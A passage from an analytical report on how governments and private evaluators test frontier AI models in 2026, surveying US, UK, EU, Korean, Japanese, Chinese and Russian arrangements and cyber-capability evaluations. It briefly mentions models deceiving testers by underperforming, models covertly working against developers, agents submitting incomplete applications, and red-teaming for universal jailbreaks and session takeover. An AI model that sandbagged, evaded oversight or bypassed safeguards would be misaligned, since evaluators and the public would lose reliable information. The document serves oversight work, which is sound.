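The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said at the time that the centre had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

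Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its release and do other research with the company. The developer provides the model, often with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from CAISI and other parts of government test it, in a classified environment if necessary. The evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies convened by CAISI. Because of the taskforce, CAISI, which is a small office, does not have to employ its own specialist in every kind of weapon, and developers do not have to negotiate with each agency separately.

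Finally, the centre shares what it has learned, and the developer decides what to do about it, since the centre cannot block a release.

Access by agreement can lead to quick fixes when the company cooperates. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI says early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built. The team then attacked the released version and found a way to take over a user's session, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Early access may have saved the team time, but an agreement that ended at launch would have been less useful because the team found the flaw in the released version.

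The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable pace for an office of its size. But the total includes evaluations done both before and after release, and NIST did not list the models with the total. The public therefore cannot tell from the figure how many models the centre evaluated early enough to influence their release, how long it had to test each one, or which important models it never evaluated.

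In an early joint evaluation, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives a public, high-level overview of the work. Two governments can learn more from a joint test than from separate ones if they bring different skills, and the company has to arrange access only once.

### The Super Intelligence Force

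On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body above the agencies. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre.

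The force coordinates policy and does not test models itself. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and failures, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

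Clayton's public statements have been tougher than the voluntary agreements. He said on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said the force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He recalled that after Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, the government immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. A senior official can evidently put pressure on a developer even without a special AI law.

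Mandatory incident reporting would require a company to tell the government about an accident, but it would not give evaluators any new right to examine a model before one happened. Clayton also wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that does not hold companies back, which suggests that he sees reporting as an addition to the agreements rather than the start of a licensing system.

### The British institute

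The British AI Security Institute also relies on agreements, and its work with OpenAI shows how much a company can hand over. From May 2025 the institute tested the safeguards that were meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI lists what it provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- "helpful-only" models, with certain refusals removed;
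- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the option of switching off individual safeguards to test the others separately.

The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to change its software or retrain its filters.

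This access made the attacks easier than they would be for a real criminal, who could not read the monitor's reasoning and would risk a ban after each failed attempt. An attack that worked for the institute might therefore not work in public. But the inside information saved the testers weeks of guessing, and a patient criminal might eventually find some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. The company has an interest in reporting success, though its account is more believable because it includes repeated failures.

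Unlike a single test before launch, the continuing arrangement also let the institute check whether a fix worked and let OpenAI build special test versions in response to the institute's findings. Both require staff who stay with one company's systems for months, and not every government can afford them.

Comparisons with the American centre by the Associated Press and Transformer imply that the institute has roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. It has more staff than the American centre and more money per employee to spend on computing time and outside experts.

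The institute can publish its results jointly with the Americans, as it did for o1, or in research papers with companies, as it did with Anthropic on data poisoning. Other findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The developer makes the final decision about what a system card includes, so it may leave out some of the institute's findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

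### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the longest-standing American agreements, promised further access in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Later that month, in the White House Accord, leading companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have since named are private, and most are non-profits. Government evaluators may benefit from what these organisations publish, but the arrangements don't embed government evaluators in the companies.

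Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

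On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's network architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions about risks. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text.

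Anthropic is building three tiers of access around this arrangement. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR has third-tier access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the first tier by reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

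The first results appeared three weeks later. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models do much of its research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who could only chat with the models could hardly have challenged the company on this point, because much of the evidence was in non-public data.

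The public has to take much of that judgement on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms.

OpenAI took longer and offered less, announcing pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December. OpenAI also plans two assessments with METR. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training.

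| Evaluator | Work | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams | No customer data, privileged information or architecture; redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff contacts; redactions |
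| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Questions to checkpoints; transcripts and monitoring records of that run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests | No publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

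None of this amounts to an employee's access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that apparently only two of the four groups could talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

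In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and thought the pilots might well satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right. By early December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a programme that could grow into what it promised. The pilots are still valuable because Transluce can read raw reasoning and will test at least one model available only inside OpenAI, and the public can do neither.

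### Refusals, delays and narrower terms

The agreements do not let the American centre or the British institute penalise a developer that declines to share a model. Such refusals are also hard to document. When no result is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the company refused, the centre or institute was busy, or the findings are secret. Private evaluators have left a better record because several of them insist on publishing the terms they work under.

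Time limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had too much material to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong.

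A company can also agree to an assessment but limit its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo Research accepted that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

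OpenAI has a legitimate worry, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret. But the rule makes it harder to report problems that people mention in conversation and never write down. Employees who heard that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues in October may also hesitate to volunteer information, whatever the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report.

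Reviewers can negotiate better terms. In October, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open, and METR's agreement includes the right to publish without a veto.

Once an agreement is in force, an evaluator's main remedy is to tell people what it could not see. Transluce will report which additional access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the pilot. NIST mentioned no comparable right for its own evaluators when it announced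 the May agreements, so a private non-profit may be freer than the American government's testing centre to say publicly that a company has refused a request.

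## Systems that rest on legal duties

Where the law requires developers to provide access, the state can issue an order or a fine if one withholds information. Japan is a rare documented case of what happens without that threat. Its AI law lets the government investigate problems but sets no penalty for companies that refuse to help. In November 2026 a government working group recorded that some companies had not cooperated with investigations, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It did not name the companies.

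At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary agreements, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the view that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking the commitments they made with the White House. California and some other states have passed laws for the largest models, with civil penalties of up to $1 million.

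### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. Developers must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training material. They have further duties if the model poses systemic risk. This roughly means a risk of serious harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through products that use them.

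The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. For a standard language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest models in the data poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, therefore needed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the European threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would be well above the threshold, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

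Training compute is easy to calculate but a poor measure of a model's abilities, since better methods can give a smaller model the same abilities. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

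Article 55 of the act lists what the developer of such a model must do:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

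These duties cover risks the developer doesn't yet know about, because the testing has to help identify risks. But the article doesn't specify how thoroughly a developer must look for them.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other developers have to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

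The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their own model could cause. They work out how each harm could happen, collect evidence from sources such as research papers and past incidents, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must also be as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as likely criminals would be, and must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming.

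The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, including why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code calls for independent external evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The British institute obtained similar access from OpenAI by agreement, but a company that signs the European code has much less freedom to withdraw that access later.

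On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. For these tests, the developer may have to provide access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and hand over source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. If the tests raise a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require countermeasures. It can also restrict the model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

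A comparison by Japanese officials, cited by 日本時事新聞, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for neglecting its duties, refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information.

This position is much stronger than the American centre's. However, the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. An accident during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may therefore fall outside the act, although signatories to the code are asked to assess risks throughout a model's life.

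The Commission's right to test a model is also of limited use without specialists, computing power and enough time with the model to find abilities that the developer missed. The Commission can appoint outside experts, which should help. But many of the best already work for developers or for evaluators that developers pay, so it may struggle to find people who are both expert and independent.

### South Korea

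South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Some of its rules cover "high-impact" uses of AI, such as medical care and hiring, whatever the size of the model. Article 32 matters most for latent risks. It applies to AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and have a system for detecting and handling accidents. They report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

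The decree sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore fall under the European duties but not the Korean one. The Korean duty applies only to systems above the limit that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry said no model in the world yet met all these conditions.

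The last condition is awkward for latent risks because somebody has to judge that a system could do serious harm before its operator has a duty to look for it. A high compute threshold on its own would be cruder, but it would cover a model that nobody had yet recognised as dangerous.

If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate, and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. A company can be fined for a poor risk assessment only if it ignores such an order, and the fine is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea for the ministry to deal with, and they risk the same fine if they don't. No major developer would change its plans to avoid a fine this small, so the order and the bad publicity probably matter more.

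The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not impose fines and will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. This has given companies time to learn the rules but left the government little chance to find out whether they work.

Much of the reform work in 2026 has aimed to keep AI laws consistent with each other. In *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, 박 (2026) reported that members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which has government and private members, adopted a framework for future legislation, under which ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one.

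The framework also calls for clearer expectations for businesses, an immediate response when AI causes harm, and laws to fill the gap left by the Basic Act, which exempts AI used only for defence or national security. If South Korea strengthens the duty on large models, it will probably do so by amending the Basic Act.

### Japan

Japan's AI Act, in full force since 1 September 2025, was written mainly to promote the technology. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI Basic Plan to guide the government's own policy. Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business are supposed to cooperate with public policy. Under Article 16, the state can collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and offer companies guidance and advice. Neither article carries a penalty, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討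 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

Article 16 is poorly suited to latent risks because it refers to violations that have already happened. The Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the law. At its first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members discussed whether the state should be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. Some thought it might be time to make certain disclosures compulsory. Others warned that companies would become too cautious if they couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them. The group also discussed emergency orders and models with public weights whose developer is unknown and so couldn't be sent an order.

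On 11 November the group's secretariat proposed a narrow scope for binding rules. It saw a strong need for binding law only where a model above a certain level of ability creates one of a few specified kinds of risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The proposal included a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

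A fuller outline followed on 18 November. It focuses on misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosives terrorism, and on unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The working group comes close to making latent risk a reason for legislation, because it wants rules for "unknown risks" that existing laws cannot handle and for cases where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a realistic prospect.

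The duties would apply to companies whose AI services could play a central part in such harm. They would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their services. The government may exclude specialised products with little potential for harm. It would also be cautious about imposing the same duties on a company that builds another developer's model into its product, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

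The outline recommends "indirect" penalties. For example, a developer might breach the duty to take safety measures by never testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would face a penalty only if officials then requested a report or told it what to do, and it failed to comply.

Indirect penalties would probably work against companies that refuse to cooperate, which Japan has evidently encountered. They are less useful against a developer that hasn't looked for a danger, because officials need a reason to ask about it. The Japanese AI Safety Institute could provide that reason through its own testing. The outline would expand the institute's role but doesn't specify how far, so it is unclear whether the institute would gain a right to examine models.

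Supporters of indirect penalties can reply that no developer can find every danger, and that a company could be punished for missing something its competitors would also have missed. Fear of punishment might also discourage a company from telling the government about a danger it discovers late. The outline stresses predictable rules, protection of trade secrets and consistency with foreign law. These aims overlap with requests from companies the group consulted.

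The outline does not yet include a capability threshold, the size of the penalties or a date for sending a bill to parliament. According to 日本時事新聞, the group had discussed the European and American compute thresholds at its first meeting. Members objected that the compute needed for a given ability will fall, so the law should also rely on direct measurements of what models can do. Direct measurements would suit latent risks better, provided someone runs the right tests.

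### China

China comes closest to a licensing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies must complete this process before launching a public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration had listed 346 registered services by the end of March 2025.

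TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The developer samples its training data, checks its safeguards and keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks, including content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. Staff check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

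A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. This may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a single correct set of instructions for making a nerve agent could be enough for a terrorist. Most of the 31 risks also concern the content of a model's answers, so a model that passes easily could still have an undetected ability to break into computers.

Chinese authorities can ask a provider where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give technical help with inspections. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. As in Europe, the main check can therefore miss dangers that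 arise while a developer uses a model internally.

Some newer Chinese work focuses more on what models can do. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which TC260 prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, warns of more automated and larger-scale cyberattacks. Its preface says self-improving AI could develop too quickly for people to predict or control. The framework proposes technical countermeasures for each main category of risk, and its appendices explain how to grade risks and manage AI agents. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new systems under official supervision.

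ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes the framework's contents as recommendations. The authorities released the framework on 14 September 2026. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said safeguards had to keep up with AI so that it would not get out of control. A developer that ignores the framework does not automatically face a penalty, but recommendations from TC260 can become more important over time. For example, the committee's 2024 testing document became the basis for a national standard in 2025.

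China is also building a state-led safety benchmark, a common set of tests that would make it easier for officials to compare developers' results. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that it would address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The tests would help less with hidden risks if companies learned to train their models for them.

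### Russia

Russia's approach focuses on national control. On 26 July 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a law on large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a critical account by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, gives the law's start date as 1 September 2026. According to Interfax (2026), the government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models that qualify as "sovereign" or "national". Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said that AI models must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values".

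Reserving uses for approved models can protect the state from foreign companies that might switch off a service or alter a model, but it does not reveal whether a Russian model has hidden dangers. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes an earlier Russian proposal that came closer to doing that by requiring testing and security certification. Radmila Radzivil, a lawyer interviewed by the technology news site CNews, thinks the July law shifted the focus from comprehensive regulation to support for large foundation models.

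Broader rules could come from the digital ministry. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* reports on a draft government decree that would make the ministry the central body for AI regulation and route draft laws and other official acts on AI through it. The ministry argued that unclear rights and duties were holding AI back, and that using AI without safety measures could harm people's lives, health and property. Almost 28,000 developers, service owners and operators would be affected, and the ministry estimated their costs at nearly 3 billion roubles.

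The Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked the ministry to exclude online marketplaces because it feared that later rules would extend to ordinary search and recommendation systems. The ministry refused, though it told CNews that the text was not final and that it was still working with businesses and other agencies. The decree could have taken effect on 1 October 2026 at the earliest. It would mainly authorize the ministry to prepare rules, so specific duties to test models or hand over results would have to come later.

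Experts interviewed by CNews mostly supported keeping the marketplaces in, because one mistake by a marketplace's model can affect millions of customers before anyone complains. But Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects for businesses, warned that marketplaces might have to report on the same algorithms twice, since a separate law on online platforms also regulates them. The extra reports would not necessarily give the state any new information about the models.

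Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said on 6 October 2026 that the authorities and business should together set limits on what AI agents may do (RIA Novosti, *Нужно задать границы полномочий ИИ-агентов, заявил Мишустин*, 2026). At a government meeting on AI in November, he said that the digital ministry was testing Russian AI agents for office work in state bodies (Vedomosti, *Мишустин*, 2026).

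On 26 November Putin said Russia must control the safety of its AI models itself, RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026) reported. AiF's *Путин* adds that he wants the country to set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of foundation models. One of his reasons was that a model trained on foreign values could influence millions of people without their noticing. He also wants legal rules for AI agents, according to Kommersant's *Орешкин призвал не включаться в «безумную гонку» бюджетов ИИ*.

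Hidden influence of this kind can be a real risk, since users may not notice a bias that appears only on certain subjects. But a state that decides which values are correct can also use safety rules to suppress criticism. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center argues that political pressure is already turning Russian models into propaganda tools. Its account is openly hostile to the Russian government, but the explicit official references to values make the concern hard to dismiss.

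CNews' *«Человек останется в кибербезопасности»* (2026) reports that, according to Lidia Vitkova of the Russian security company Gazinformservice, organisations that use AI often know what a system is supposed to do but have no documents about its architecture or data flows. A legal duty to pass such documents along the supply chain would help users find dangers that arise when they connect a model to other software.

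### Duties in force and duties on paper

China has the longest record of enforcement. Its regulators routinely handle filings, and local officials have punished providers. In 2024, officials in Chongqing's Nanchuan district warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced prohibited content and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. Such penalties show that officials enforce the content rules to some extent, but they are much weaker evidence that the system can detect dangerous abilities in AI models.

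In the European Union, developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. South Korea's duties are also law, but a grace period rules out fines until at least January 2027. In Japan, compulsory safety measures, reports and orders are still only proposals. Russia has enacted its law on foundation models, but the ministry's broader powers were still in draft when CNews described them.

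| Rules | Who is covered | What the developer must do | What the state may do | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Demand documents, test the model, require countermeasures, restrict or withdraw it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force; fines possible since August 2026 |
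| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of advanced, potentially harmful systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks over the life cycle, prepare for accidents, report results | Demand documents, investigate, order corrections | 30 million won for ignoring an order | In force; grace period for fines |
| Japan, AI Act of 2025 | Companies that use AI in business | Cooperate with public policy | Collect information, give guidance and advice | None | In force; some companies have not cooperated |
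| Japan, outline of November 2026 | Providers of highly capable AI with enough use in Japan | Take safety measures, report serious harm, answer requests | Demand reports, make recommendations, issue orders | For failing to report or comply; amount undecided | Proposal |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Assess security and file before launch | Inspect, demand information on data and algorithms, suspend the service | Warning, suspension, or fines under other laws | Enforced, mainly for content |
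| China, Framework 3.0 | Developers, providers and users of AI | Follow recommendations on risks and countermeasures | No separate powers | None of its own | Guidance |
| Russia, law of July 2026 | Large foundation models | Meet the criteria for sovereign or national models to qualify for reserved uses | Reserve sensitive uses for these models | Exclusion from reserved uses | Start date 1 September 2026 |
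| Russia, digital ministry decree | Almost 28,000 developers, owners and operators | Follow rules still to be written | Prepare rules on AI safety | Not set in the draft | Draft under revision when last reported |

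## How hidden risks are searched for

Once evaluators have access to a model, whether a company grants it or a law requires it, they have to decide which dangers to look for and how. The best-documented searches concern hacking, where evaluators can build an imitation company for a model to attack and use a computer to check whether the attack worked.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced.

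An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, what resources they would have, and what the model would contribute. In AISI's scenario, an intruder already has access to a company's network and wants to control all of it. Because the intruder starts inside, even a complete success does not show that the model could break in from outside.

The evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for the harm. AISI has 95 short hacking tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In such tasks, the model must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Real attacks combine dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An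 attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

To elicit the model's full capabilities, AISI told it to attack and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model's performance kept improving up to that limit, so a criminal with a larger budget could probably get further than AISI did.

Evaluators run each task several times. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI also graded partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A pass-or-fail grade would not have distinguished Opus 4.6, which typically got halfway, from models that barely got started.

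A correct flag does not prove that a model has the ability being tested, since the model may have found the flag by a route the evaluators did not intend. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. Transcripts can be extremely long, and AISI has released software, such as Inspect Scout and Transect, that helps evaluators find the passages to read closely.

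Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, whose engineers need enough detail to reproduce a problem. But a public report usually has to leave out the steps of a successful attack.

The developer may have a new version of the model by then, and it can be considerably more dangerous even if its name hasn't changed. Within weeks, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of the improvement. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

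### Tests of ability and tests of safeguards

Evaluators have five main methods, which differ in the latent risks they can find.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Skills that people could misuse | Skills nobody thought to test; harmful behaviour nobody requested |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Ways around refusals, filters and monitors | How much harm the model could do once someone gets past them |
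| Agent tests in simulated environments | Harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative | Behaviour that appears only outside a simulation |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Aims a model acquired in training and does not disclose | Aims that leave few traces in its answers or training data |
| Inspection of model internals | Concepts that influence an answer but do not appear in it | Patterns that researchers cannot interpret |

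Capability tests are the most common way to search for hidden risks. In chemistry and biology, evaluators can ask open-ended questions, request laboratory protocols and describe experiments for the model to troubleshoot. By late 2025, the best models outperformed experts with PhDs on all three, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These tests are relatively safe to run, but they cannot show whether a novice using the model's advice would succeed in a real laboratory.

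A failed capability test is hard to interpret. The Cooling Tower test imitates the network of an organisation with operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed the test because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, before it could properly attempt the industrial part. AISI therefore warned readers not to conclude that this checkpoint was bad at attacking operational technology.

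Tests can also miss risks when their designers decide in advance which weakness the model should find. Irregular, a private testing company, avoids this in its FrontierCyber tests, which use current commercial software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such open-ended tests can show that a model is able to find flaws nobody knew about, but when a model fails, the evaluators may not know whether the target had a usable flaw.

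Red-teaming of safeguards tests whether a criminal could access the model's abilities in the released product. The Japanese AI Safety Institute has published a guide to this work. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, testers first write risk scenarios and attack scenarios, then attack the system, and finally report the results.

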